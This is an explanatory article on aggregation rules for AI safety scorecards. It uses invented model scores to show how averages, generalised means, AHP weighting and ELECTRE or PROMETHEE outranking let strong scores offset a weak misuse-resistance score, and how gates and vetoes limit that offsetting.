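# Non-compensatory aggregation in AI safety scorecards

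## What does it mean for one score to offset another?

An AI safety scorecard is a published table that scores AI models, or the companies behind them, on several criteria, such as resistance to misuse or honesty. It usually also gives an overall grade or rank, and the procedure that combines the separate scores into that result is called the aggregation rule. The most familiar rule is the average. Averaging matters a good deal for safety because it lets a better score on coding offset a poor score on resistance to misuse.

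A rule is compensatory if a surplus on one criterion can fully make up for a deficit on another at a constant rate, and non-compensatory if no surplus elsewhere can raise the result above what the weak criterion allows. Many rules fall between the two.

The problem is older than AI, since economists and statisticians who build indices of national wellbeing have long had to decide whether income can offset environmental damage. Of two families of methods used in sustainability assessment, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) permits such offsetting and outranking methods forbid it only in part, though both are sometimes credited with forbidding it.

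### Ranking, grading and releasing

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in each domain, choosing their own weights. The final scores are averages of the experts' assessments. The institute says the scorecard is meant to make safety practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on the companies.

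A developer or an outside evaluator writes an evaluation report about one AI system before its release. The usual form is the system card that AI companies publish alongside a new model. The report gives separate results for how the model did on measures of ability, how often it went along with dangerous requests, and whether it misled its users. It doesn't have to include an overall score, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether to release the model.

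People want to use such results for at least three purposes, which are easy to confuse: ranking several models, grading a single one, and deciding whether a model may be released. In decision theory, *Electre-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2021) lists four kinds of problem, which are choosing the best option, ranking all of them, sorting each into ordered categories fixed in advance, and describing them. An evaluation report on its own describes models, and a league table ranks them. Letter grades sort models into categories, and so does a release decision, with two categories instead of five.

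A ranking only compares models with each other, so one model comes first even if all of them are dangerous. A grade should mean the same thing whichever other models are in the table, which requires fixed standards. A release decision needs a standard too, and the people making it must also decide something that a ranking can leave open, namely whether any result is so bad that nothing else in the report matters.

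### Four choices on the way to one number

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the building of an index into ten steps, which include defining what to measure, filling in missing data and charting the results. Four choices made during these steps determine how far scores can offset each other: which criteria to include, how to put them on a common scale (normalisation), how to weight them, and how to combine them.

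An invented example helps here. Neither of these models exists, and all the scores run from 0 to 100 with higher being better.

| | Capability | Misuse resistance | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Model Q | 75 | 70 | 70 | 68 |

Model P scores higher than Model Q on three of the four criteria but scores badly on the fourth. Model Q has middling scores on all four. With equal weights, P has the higher arithmetic mean, 71.25 to 70.75.

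That half-point lead is fragile, and changing the criteria alone can widen it. Suppose the scorecard reports capability as three separate benchmarks, and each model gets the same score on all three. With six equally weighted columns, capability counts for half of the average, though nobody decided it should, and P leads by 79.2 to 72.2. The OECD warns that equal weights on the variables can mean unequal weights on the dimensions they belong to, and that including strongly correlated indicators can amount to counting one thing twice.

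Normalisation can distort the comparison even more. The common min-max method gives the lowest value in the comparison a 0 and the highest a 1. With only P and Q in the table, P becomes 1, 0, 1, 1 and Q becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Their averages are now 0.75 and 0.25, which no longer reflect that Q trailed on privacy by 12 points and led on misuse by 40. Fixed endpoints, chosen before anyone sees the results, avoid this problem. This section assumes that the invented scores above already use such endpoints.

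Equal weighting, which most composite indices use, is itself a choice, and in the example a small change in the weights reverses the ranking. If misuse resistance has a weight of w and the other three criteria share the rest equally, P scores 85 − 55w and Q scores 71 − w. The two tie when w is about 26 per cent, so P wins under equal weighting, where w is 25 per cent, and Q wins at 27 per cent.

### A scale from full offsetting to none

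The last choice is the aggregation rule itself. A single formula, the generalised mean, covers most of the candidates that produce a score:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here the x's are the scores, the w's are weights that add up to 1, and p is an exponent that the index's designer chooses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

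What changes along the way is the substitution rate: how many points on one criterion make up for the loss of one point on another. For criteria j and k under the generalised mean, it is

(wⱼ / wₖ) × (xₖ / xⱼ)^(1−p)

This is the number of points on k that compensate for one point lost on j. When p is 1, the second factor disappears and the rate is constant. When p is below 1, the rate rises as xⱼ falls, so the worse a model already does on misuse, the more points it needs on another dimension to offset a further loss. Economists summarise the ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which for this family is 1/(1−p). It is infinite for the arithmetic mean and zero for the minimum. The table scores Models P and Q under four settings, with equal weights. The fourth column shows how many capability points Model P would need, at its current scores, to offset losing one more point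 of misuse resistance.

| Rule | p | Elasticity | Price for P | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | infinite | 1 | 71.25 | 70.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (limit) | 1 | about 3.2 | 65.35 | 70.70 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | about 10 | 58.09 | 70.66 |
| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | 0 | no amount suffices | 30 | 68 |

Q barely changes because its scores are close together, while P drops sharply. The order flips at a p of roughly 0.9, so in this case even a slight penalty for uneven scores is enough to put Q first.

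In their 2026 review of wellbeing indices, *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues call the arithmetic mean fully compensatory, anything with a finite p below 1 partially compensatory, and the minimum non-compensatory.

The middle category deserves some suspicion because "partially" can cover a wide range of offsetting. A model that scores 30 on misuse resistance and 100 on everything else has a geometric mean of 74.0, which is higher than Q's 70.7. The geometric mean penalizes the low score, but the perfect scores still make up for it. Under the harmonic mean, the same model gets 63.2 and ranks below Q. Only a score of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other scores, so a model that scores 1 on misuse resistance avoids that result.

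Besides fairness, a reason to set p below 1 is that it gives people more incentive to improve their weakest scores. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, uses the example of a country that scores 10.0 on food, 8.6 on water and 1.4 on sanitation. Under the arithmetic mean, one extra point on either water or sanitation raises the total by 4.5 per cent. Under the geometric mean, an extra point raises it by 4.1 per cent for water and 20.4 per cent for sanitation. Likewise, under the geometric mean, a developer with a limited budget and a weak misuse score would gain more from an extra point on misuse than from one on a stronger score.

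Ranking models by their minimum score prevents any offsetting, but it ignores all their other scores. A model with 31 on all four criteria beats Model P under that rule, though it is far worse on three of them and hardly better on the fourth. A single noisy test can also decide the whole result. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a release decision about a dangerous failure, but they seem too serious for a general ranking.

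### The other meaning of "non-compensatory"

Decision theorists use "non-compensatory" in a second, very different sense, which goes back to Peter Fishburn's *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976). In this sense, a preference between two options is non-compensatory if it depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on how large the differences are. More exactly, take any two pairs of options, x against y and z against w. If x beats y on the same criteria on which z beats w, and y beats x on the same criteria on which w beats z, the two preferences must match, so that x ranks above y exactly when z ranks above w.

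Majority voting among criteria fits this definition. In the example, Model P is ahead on capability, honesty and privacy, and Q is ahead on misuse resistance, so P wins by three votes to one. If P's misuse resistance falls from 30 to 0, each criterion still favours the same model, and P still wins by three votes to one. A rule can therefore be non-compensatory in Fishburn's ordinal sense and still let a model with a catastrophic score win.

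Conversely, a rule can prevent rescue completely and still fail Fishburn's test, as the minimum does. If P's misuse resistance rises from 30 to 69, it is still one point below Q's, so each criterion favours the same model as before. But the minimum now puts P ahead, by 69 to 68, where before it put Q ahead. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the gap, which Fishburn's definition rules out.

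da Silva Vieira and colleagues make the same point about countries: one that is very poor on a single indicator can still win most of its pairwise comparisons. Fishburn himself was candid about how much the definition lets through. Criterion 1 may outweigh criterion 2 and outweigh criterion 3, and still lose to the two of them together. In that sense, Fishburn remarks, compensatory effects remain possible among the criteria. Strong results can still gang up on a weak one. They just do it by headcount.

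Fishburn proved another result in the same paper that limits how useful the ordinal definition can be for a scorecard. If the rule must produce a complete ranking without cycles, and each criterion has at least three levels that the rule tells apart, the only ordinally non-compensatory rule is the lexicographic one, which ranks by the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. With misuse resistance first, Q beats P. But a model with 71 on misuse and 5 on everything else would also beat Q, because it scores one point higher on misuse. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2019), in *The Ordinal Input for Cardinal Output Approach of Non-compensatory Composite Indicators*, think this contradicts the idea of a composite index, which is supposed to take account of all the criteria. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting, but only because majority voting can produce cycles,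 with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

From here on, "non-compensatory" means that nothing can rescue a bad score. Where Fishburn's ordinal sense is at issue, it goes by that name.

### Weights are prices

The weights in a weighted sum determine how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. People setting weights for a scorecard generally ask how important each criterion is, which is the wrong question here. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, ask how much a country that loses one unit on variable j must gain on variable r to keep the same index value. To a first approximation, the answer is the index's sensitivity to j divided by its sensitivity to r. In a weighted sum those sensitivities are the weights, so the required gain is wⱼ/wᵣ, whatever the country's scores. Weights of 0.4 on misuse resistance and 0.2 on capability mean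 only that a two-point gain in capability offsets a one-point loss in misuse resistance.

How much one score offsets another is different from how important each one is, as a change of units shows. In Munda and Nardo's example, an index treats the loss of one percentage point of protected species as equal to a gain of 100 million euros in GDP. If somebody switches the index to GDP per head, the weight on GDP has to change by a huge factor to keep roughly the same trade-off, though nobody has changed their mind about how much species or money matter.

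The same thing can happen to Models P and Q without anyone noticing. Suppose no serious model scores below 50 on capability, so the people running the scorecard rescale that criterion, moving the old 50 to 0 and keeping 100 at 100. P's capability score is now 90 and Q's is 50. With the weights still equal, P's lead grows from half a point to five and a half, at 70 to 64.5, because each old point of capability now offsets twice as many points of misuse resistance as before. To undo this, capability would need half the weight of each other criterion.

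*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) shows that, in the more general formula, the rate at which one score substitutes for another depends on the weights, on how steeply each raw measurement converts into a score, and, unless p is 1, on the scores themselves. The ratio of the weights equals the actual trade-off only in a plain weighted sum with equally steep conversions. The paper gives the example of the Human Development Index of the time, which took the logarithm of income before averaging. The index implied that one more year of life expectancy was worth nearly 7,000 dollars in Belgium and about 300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

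One sound way to set the weights in a weighted sum is the trade-off method, which Munda and Nardo describe. An evaluator takes two options that differ on only two criteria, adjusts one score until the options seem equally good, and calculates the weights from that. For a scorecard, the evaluator might ask how many extra points of capability would make up for a drop in misuse resistance from 70 to 60. If they answer that no number would, then no weighted sum with positive weights can represent their view.

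Weights can also mean importance, but only under a different kind of rule, in which each criterion votes for the better model. The weight is then the size of the vote, and the units don't matter. Munda and Nardo conclude that anyone who wants importance weights must use a voting rule of this kind. Such a rule fixes the meaning of the weights, but Model P can still win despite its weak misuse resistance. With equal votes, P beats Q by 0.75 to 0.25, and misuse resistance would need more than half of the total vote to reverse that by itself. Some outranking methods add a veto threshold, so that a large enough deficit on one criterion can block a win.

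### What a pass mark can block

Real decisions seldom rest on an average alone. There is usually a pass mark, but whether it excludes a model with a very low safety score depends on the weights.

Suppose a scorecard takes a weighted sum of scores from 0 to 100, with weights that add up to 1, and sets a pass mark of t. A model that scores zero on criterion j, which has weight wⱼ, can total at most 100(1 − wⱼ), by scoring 100 on everything else. So a model can pass with a zero on j if 100(1 − wⱼ) is at least t, but not otherwise.

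When four criteria have equal weight, a model that scores zero on one of them can still average up to 75, so a pass mark of 70 does not guarantee that it fails. For example, a model with scores of 95, 0, 95 and 95 averages 71.25, the same as Model P, and passes. Adding criteria makes a zero easier to offset because each criterion carries less weight. With ten equally weighted criteria, a model with one zero can average up to 90.

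There are two obvious repairs, and neither is very good. The first is to put more weight on the criterion that matters. With a pass mark of 70, a zero on that criterion guarantees a fail only if its weight exceeds 30 per cent. At most three criteria can have that much weight at once, and changing the weights also changes all the exchange rates between criteria.

The second repair is to raise the pass mark. With four equally weighted criteria, any pass mark above 75 fails a model that scores zero on one of them, but a pass mark of 80 still allows a score of 20 on misuse resistance. For a pass mark t and a criterion with weight wⱼ, the lowest score that can still pass is (t − 100(1 − wⱼ))/wⱼ. Guaranteeing a minimum of 60 would therefore require a pass mark of 90. Model Q, with nothing below 68, would then fail by almost twenty points, while a model with 60 on misuse resistance and 100 on everything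 else would pass.

A pass mark on the total score constrains only the total. Limiting how low a model can score on one criterion requires a fixed minimum for that criterion, called a gate, which the model must meet before anyone looks at its other scores. A gate of 50 on misuse resistance stops Model P and lets Model Q through, whatever the weights.

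## Does AHP stop a strong score from making up for a weak one?

The standard analytic hierarchy process (AHP) turns people's judgements about importance into weights, then ranks the options by a weighted sum of their scores. A strong score can therefore make up for a weak one, so the method doesn't protect criteria such as safety. Some people credit it with doing so, perhaps because the weights are set with a lot of care. Thomas Saaty developed AHP at the Wharton School in the early 1970s, and it has become one of the most widely used methods for decisions with several criteria.

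### From judgements to weights

An AHP analysis starts with a hierarchy that has the goal at the top, then criteria, then subcriteria, and the options at the bottom. R. W. Saaty (1987), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describes one for the Finnish parliament's decision on whether to build a big power plant, and what kind. The goal was the nation's overall welfare. The criteria were the national economy; health, safety and the environment; and political factors, each with three subcriteria. The options were a coal plant, a nuclear plant and no big plant.

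Judges then compare the items on each level two at a time. For each pair of criteria, they decide which matters more and by how much. On the scale they use, 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more, with even numbers for judgments that fall in between. If misuse resistance gets a 3 against capability, capability automatically gets 1/3 against misuse resistance.

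A list of n items needs n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so the hierarchy saves a lot of work. The 37 indicators of the *AI Safety Index* would need 666 comparisons as a single list, but its six domains need only 15. The Joint Research Centre's *Step 5* (2019), another set of its training slides, recommends AHP for fewer than ten indicators.

Suppose the judges of Models P and Q consider misuse resistance three times as important as each of the other criteria, and the others equally important. Their answers fill a table:

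| | Misuse resistance | Capability | Honesty | Privacy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse resistance | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Capability | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Honesty | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Privacy | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Thomas Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, explains the last column using the weights of n stones. If a table contains the exact ratios between the weights, multiplying it by the list of weights gives a list with each weight multiplied by n. A list that a table only scales in this way is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. In the example, the first row gives 1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/6 = 2, which is four times 1/2.

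Real judgements are rarely exact ratios, so AHP uses the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, and scales its entries to add up to 1. That eigenvalue, λ, equals n when the judgements agree perfectly and exceeds n otherwise. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index of many randomly filled tables. Saaty accepts weights when the ratio is about 0.10 or less.

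For example, a judge who rates misuse resistance as three times as important as capability, and capability as three times as important as privacy, should rate misuse resistance as nine times as important as privacy. If the judge says three instead, the consistency ratio is about 0.12, and the judge should reconsider the comparisons. People often fail this test. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, asked pairs of law students to produce criteria and weights for legal questions, and discarded 12 of the 20 sets because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

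The consistency check only tests whether the judgements agree with each other. Judges who call all four criteria equally important get a perfect consistency ratio of zero, and Model P still beats Model Q with the resulting equal weights.

### The sum at the end

Once the weights are set, AHP multiplies each option's score on a criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. Thomas Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, counts this addition among the seven pillars. The OECD handbook quotes Forman (1983), who calls AHP "a compensatory decision methodology".

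With the weights in the table, Q beats P by 70.5 to 57.5. To reach the tipping point of about 26 per cent, the judges need only call misuse resistance 1.05 times as important as each other criterion. But the heavier weight doesn't prevent offsetting. It makes offsetting more expensive, as a third model shows, the earlier one with 30 on misuse resistance and 100 on everything else:

| Misuse resistance judged | Its weight | Points on one other criterion that offset one lost | P | Q | Third model |
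|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to each other criterion | 0.25 | 1 | 71.25 | 70.75 | 82.5 |
| 3 times as important | 0.50 | 3 | 57.5 | 70.5 | 65 |
| 9 times as important | 0.75 | 9 | 43.75 | 70.25 | 47.5 |

At three times the importance, the third model loses to Q but still beats a model that scores 64 on all four criteria, including misuse resistance. Even at nine times, the top of Saaty's scale, the third model beats one that scores 47 on all four.

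The same thing happens in R. W. Saaty's own worked example, in which a teenage son chooses between five colleges. Ambience got 49 per cent of the weight, reputation 24, academics 21 and location 5. Northwestern won with 0.387, although Swarthmore scored more than twice as high on both reputation and academics. Swarthmore came last on ambience, the most heavily weighted criterion, with 0.034 against Northwestern's 0.539, but still finished second overall.

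That seems fine for choosing a college, but less obviously so in the Finnish hierarchy, where cheap electricity and accident risk feed into the same total.

### A price that nobody was asked about

As in any weighted sum, the judges' answers about importance determine how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. An evaluator who calls misuse resistance "moderately" more important than capability has agreed, probably without knowing it, that three extra points of capability make up for one lost point of misuse resistance.

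Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Decision Models*, think the verbal labels can mislead because people may happily say "moderate" until they realise that it means "three times". The numbers also affect the weights a good deal. In the book's example of a student buying a car, doubling every judgement other than "equal" raises the weight of cost from 35 to 49 per cent and lowers the weights of brakes and road-holding from 12 to 6 per cent each.

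Bouyssou and colleagues also object that judges compare criteria without reference to the scales on which the options are scored. In 1990, James Dyer proposed fixing this by asking judges how much a move from the worst to the best level on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another. Bouyssou and colleagues suspect that AHP's supporters never adopted the fix because it conflicts with a basic principle of the method, that judges can assess each level of the hierarchy independently and in the same way. Dyer's question would give judges a better idea of the trade-offs they are setting, but a strong score on one criterion could still make up for a weak score on another.

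### How a third model can reverse the first two

So far the example has used fixed scores from 0 to 100. In its original form, AHP compares the options in pairs as well, and gives each option a share of the total on each criterion. Saaty calls this relative measurement. Belton and Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding an option, even a copy of an existing one, can reverse the order of the others. This well-known side effect is called rank reversal.

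Models P and Q can show how it works. Suppose all four criteria have equal weight and the judges' comparisons match the ratios between the scores. P then gets 95/170 of the capability total and 30/100 of the misuse total, and so on. Q comes out ahead, by 0.517 to 0.483. (The plain average put P ahead, but turning scores into shares changes the exchange rates.) Now add Model R, which scores 100 on misuse resistance and 20 on everything else:

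| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q only | 0.483 | 0.517 | |
| With R added | 0.399 | 0.390 | 0.211 |

P is now first, though neither P nor Q has changed and R is last by a wide margin. Adding R doubles the total on misuse resistance from 100 to 200, so Q's 40-point lead there shrinks from 40 per cent of the total to 20 per cent. The totals on the other criteria hardly change. Entering a very safe but otherwise useless model has therefore made misuse resistance count for less.

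R. W. Saaty replies that relative measurement is meant for cases where an option's priority should depend on the number and quality of the other options. That's reasonable when, for example, a buyer values owning something rare. It's hard to see why it should apply to an AI scorecard, where adding R gives no new information about P or Q.

The Saatys recommend absolute measurement, or the ratings mode, when an option's score shouldn't depend on the other options. Judges first compare the grades themselves, deciding for instance how much better "excellent" is than "good", and then grade each option on each criterion. Adding a new model can't change the grades of the old ones, so this kind of rank reversal disappears.

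But the ratings mode still adds up the weighted scores, so a strong score can make up for a weak one. Suppose "excellent" counts as 1, "good" as 0.5 and "poor" as 0.125, and misuse resistance gets half of the weight. A model that is poor on misuse resistance and excellent on everything else then scores 0.5625, which is higher than the 0.5 for a model that is good on everything.

Another variant multiplies the weighted scores instead of adding them. It avoids the reversal because R changes P's and Q's shares on each criterion by the same factor, which cancels out when the two are compared. But it amounts to a weighted geometric mean, so a strong score can still partly make up for a weak one.

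### A ranking of language models by trustworthiness

Researchers now use AHP to evaluate language models. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to pick the more important of two grading criteria for a given prompt, and derives the weights from the principal eigenvector. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) adapts AHP to judge language models' outputs.

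*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) is the study closest to a safety scorecard. Seven experts with backgrounds in computer science and statistics compared five criteria: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. They used "hesitant fuzzy" AHP, which lets a judge answer with a range, such as "at least high importance", instead of a single number. The researchers averaged the lower and upper ends of these ranges across the experts and derived the weights from the midpoints. Fairness got the most weight and explainability the least.

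The same experts then scored seven models from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and a weighted sum of their average scores produced the ranking:

| Model | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.94 |

DeepSeek V3 scored 3.00 on safety, which Aksoy and colleagues say raises significant concerns about using it in high-stakes settings. The ranking method had no rule to account for that concern. It added the safety score to the other scores, and DeepSeek finished above Mistral. The fuzzy part of the method doesn't change this, because it affects only how the weights are obtained.

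A model with the same safety score of 3.00 could have had a much higher total. If safety had a fifth of the weight, the model would need to average about 7.7 on the other criteria to match GPT-4o's total. That average is high, but the experts gave some scores in that range, such as the top robustness score of 8.14.

AHP allows a model with weak safety to win, but that didn't happen in the study's actual ranking. The researchers reran it under 11 other sets of weights, including some that put 90 or 99 per cent on a single criterion, and GPT-4o came first every time. It must have been at or very near the top on safety as well.

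The ranking is weak evidence about the models themselves. All the scores are opinions, not test results, and the same people set the weights and gave the scores. GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, finished well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may reflect the experts' familiarity with the models more than the models' trustworthiness.

AHP weights can't enforce a minimum on each criterion, so people who want one have to add it separately. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring scheme for language models in finance, offers AHP as one of five ways to set the weights on its seven dimensions. For high-stakes regulated work, it also recommends an overall score of at least 4.0 and no dimension below 3, and a 0 or 1 on any dimension disqualifies the model.

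### Can AHP weights go into an outranking method?

The OECD handbook seems to rule out, as a fix, keeping the AHP weights and replacing the sum with an outranking method, in which each criterion counts for or against the claim that one option is at least as good as another. Outranking methods need weights that measure importance, but the handbook describes AHP weights as trade-offs and warns against reading them as importance coefficients.

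That is correct for weights inside AHP's sum, but it's less clear for the judgements behind them. The judges were asked about importance without reference to any scale, and for Munda and Nardo importance weights belong in a voting rule. On that view, standard AHP collects answers suited to voting and then uses them as trade-off rates, so the judgements may fit an outranking method better than they fit AHP. If the judges had answered Dyer's question about moving from worst to best, their answers would depend on the scales and wouldn't be suitable as votes.

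*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) describes the Simos method, a way of setting weights that is popular with users of ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods. The decision-maker lays out one card for each criterion, from least to most important, and adds blank cards where the gap should be wider. The decision-maker must also supply a number, separate from the cards, to fix how far apart the weights are.

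The judges should know what the weights will be used for, however the weights are obtained. With half of the weight on misuse resistance and a sixth on each other criterion, the weighted sum put Q ahead of P by 13 points. In a vote with the same weights, Q and P tie, because Q gets 0.5 for misuse resistance and P gets 0.5 for the other three criteria. Before reusing AHP weights as votes, an analyst should ask the judges whether they want misuse resistance to count for more than any two of the other criteria but only as much as all three together.

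## How do outranking methods limit offsetting?

Outranking methods compare options two at a time and treat each criterion as a vote on whether one option is at least as good as the other. A big lead on one criterion counts for no more than that criterion's vote. Some methods also have a veto, which blocks the conclusion that an option is at least as good as the other if it trails by enough on one criterion, regardless of the votes. Only the veto stops a very low score on a criterion such as safety from being outvoted. Without it, an outranking method can protect safety less well than a plain average does.

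Outranking methods grew out of problems with a weighted sum that a team at SEMA, a European consulting company, was using in 1965 to help firms choose new activities. According to *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005), the team noticed serious drawbacks and consulted Bernard Roy, who devised a replacement the same year. Roy called it ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality", and it became a family of methods.

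Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in a later survey also titled *Electre Methods*, give an example of the kind of result that bothers them. Two options are scored from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted criteria. Option A gets 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and option B gets 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. A has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, even though it trails by 3.1 points on the last criterion, much as Model P edges out Model Q despite Model P's poor misuse resistance. A's lead is also fragile, because B would win if its third score rose from 7.3 to 7.5.

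### Votes for, and a veto against

An ELECTRE analysis tests a claim about each ordered pair of options, such as "P is at least as good as Q". If the claim passes two tests, P outranks Q. The analyst tests the reverse claim separately.

The first test is concordance, the total weight of the criteria on which P scores at least as high as Q. With equal weights, P has a concordance of 0.75 over Q, from capability, honesty and privacy. Q has 0.25 over P, from misuse resistance. The analyst sets a minimum, the concordance threshold, which according to Figueira, Mousseau and Roy generally lies between 0.5 and 1 minus the smallest weight. Here that means between 0.5 and 0.75, so P passes and Q fails at any threshold in that range.

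The other test is discordance. The analyst gives a criterion a veto threshold, and P cannot outrank Q if Q leads on that criterion by more than the threshold. Suppose the veto threshold for misuse resistance is 30 points. Q leads by 40, so P does not outrank Q, and no improvement in P's capability, honesty or privacy can change that. Q doesn't outrank P either, because it has too few votes. ELECTRE's term for such a pair is incomparable.

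The veto depends on the gap between two models, not on how low either one scores. P could still outrank a model that scores 59 on misuse resistance and less than P on everything else, because the gap is only 29 points. If every model in the table scored about 30 on misuse resistance, the veto would never apply. A gate doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on the other models' scores.

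A veto also doesn't remove an option from consideration. ELECTRE I, the original version, produces a shortlist called the kernel. No option in the kernel outranks another, and each option outside it is outranked by at least one inside. If only P and Q are compared, both make the shortlist. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that an option incomparable to all the others is always in the kernel, so the kernel is a set of options to look at more closely, not a set of good ones. A model with 0 on misuse resistance and 100 on everything else would be in the kernel alongside Q.

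Someone also has to choose the veto threshold. In Bouyssou and colleagues' example of a student choosing a car, the veto applies when one car takes at least 1.5 seconds longer than another to cover a kilometre from a standstill. A car that takes 30.4 seconds can therefore outrank one that takes 29, but lowering the threshold to 1.4 seconds would prevent this. Bouyssou and colleagues recommend checking whether such small changes alter the conclusions.

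### When a lead is too small to count

In ELECTRE I, an option that leads by one point on a criterion gets that criterion's whole vote. That is hard to defend when the scores come from noisy tests, so later versions add two thresholds. A difference doesn't count if it is below the indifference threshold and counts in full if it is above the preference threshold. In between, the trailing option keeps a share of the vote that shrinks steadily as the gap widens.

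Suppose the thresholds are 5 and 15 points on every criterion. For the claim that Q is at least as good as P, Q gets a full vote on misuse resistance and none on capability, where it trails by 20. It gets half a vote on honesty, where it trails by 10, and 0.3 of a vote on privacy, where it trails by 12. Its concordance is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.3)/4 = 0.45, still not enough to outrank P.

If the evaluators think the tests are noisier and set the thresholds at 12 and 20 points, Q gets full votes on honesty and privacy as well, and its concordance rises to 0.75. With a concordance threshold of 0.7, Q outranks P. The veto still stops P from outranking Q, so Q wins. In Figueira, Greco and colleagues' example, option B wins in the same way, because A's three leads are mostly too small to count in full and a veto threshold of 3 points stops A from outranking B.

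### Partial vetoes in ELECTRE III

A veto with a sharp cut-off treats a deficit of 31 points very differently from one of 29. ELECTRE III, a version for ranking options, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a credibility between 0 and 1. Each criterion gets a discordance index d, which is 0 up to the preference threshold, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at the veto threshold. If c is the concordance, the credibility of "P is at least as good as Q" is

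ρ = c × ∏ (1 − dⱼ)/(1 − c)

The product covers only the criteria whose discordance is higher than c. If there are none, the credibility is c. If any criterion has a discordance of 1, the credibility is 0.

The table shows the result for P over Q. The concordance is 0.75, the preference threshold is 15 points and Q's lead on misuse resistance is 40 points.

| Veto threshold | Discordance on misuse resistance | Credibility that P is at least as good as Q |
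|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

With a veto threshold of 50, the 40-point deficit has no effect, because the discordance of 0.71 is below the concordance of 0.75. The more criteria favour P, the deeper the deficit must be to have an effect. If P won on nine of ten equally weighted criteria, the discordance on the tenth would have to exceed 0.9. So a model can still offset a safety deficit short of the full veto if it does well on enough other criteria.

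Bouyssou and colleagues doubt that the formula means much, because it multiplies and divides the two indices as if they were exact quantities. The way analysts build the indices doesn't justify that. For example, the formula gives a credibility of 0.40 both for a concordance of 0.40 with no discordance and for a concordance of 0.80 with a discordance of 0.90 on one criterion, though these look like very different situations. Bouyssou and colleagues suggest taking the lower of the concordance and 1 − d instead, which gives 0.40 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. For P over Q with a veto threshold of 50, this alternative gives about 0.29 instead of 0.75, so it seems better suited to safety.

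A later addition, the counter-veto, allows more offsetting. Roy and Roman Słowiński proposed it in 2008, and Figueira, Greco and colleagues describe it. If P's lead on some criterion is large enough, it weakens the effect of P's deficits elsewhere. The formula raises the product to the power 1 − k/n, where n is the number of criteria and k is the number on which P has such a lead. If P's 20-point lead on capability qualifies, its credibility with a veto threshold of 45 rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. A full veto still reduces credibility to zero, but short of that, the counter-veto lets high capability make up for part of a safety deficit. A scorecard meant to prevent this should omit the counter-veto.

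### PROMETHEE caps a lead but has no veto

PROMETHEE, the other well-known family of outranking methods, replaces the vote with a degree of preference. Brans, Vincke and Mareschal (1986), in *How to select and how to rank projects*, define a preference function for each criterion that turns the gap between two options into a number from 0 (no preference) to 1 (strict preference). They offer six shapes for this function. The simplest gives 1 for any lead, while others rise in steps, in a straight line or along a smooth curve.

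The overall preference for P over Q is the weighted average of the preference values for each criterion. Suppose every criterion has a linear preference function that reaches 1 at a gap of 20 points. P's leads of 20, 10 and 12 points then count as 1, 0.5 and 0.6, for an overall preference of 2.1/4 = 0.525. Q's 40-point lead on misuse resistance counts as 1, so the overall preference for Q over P is 1/4 = 0.25.

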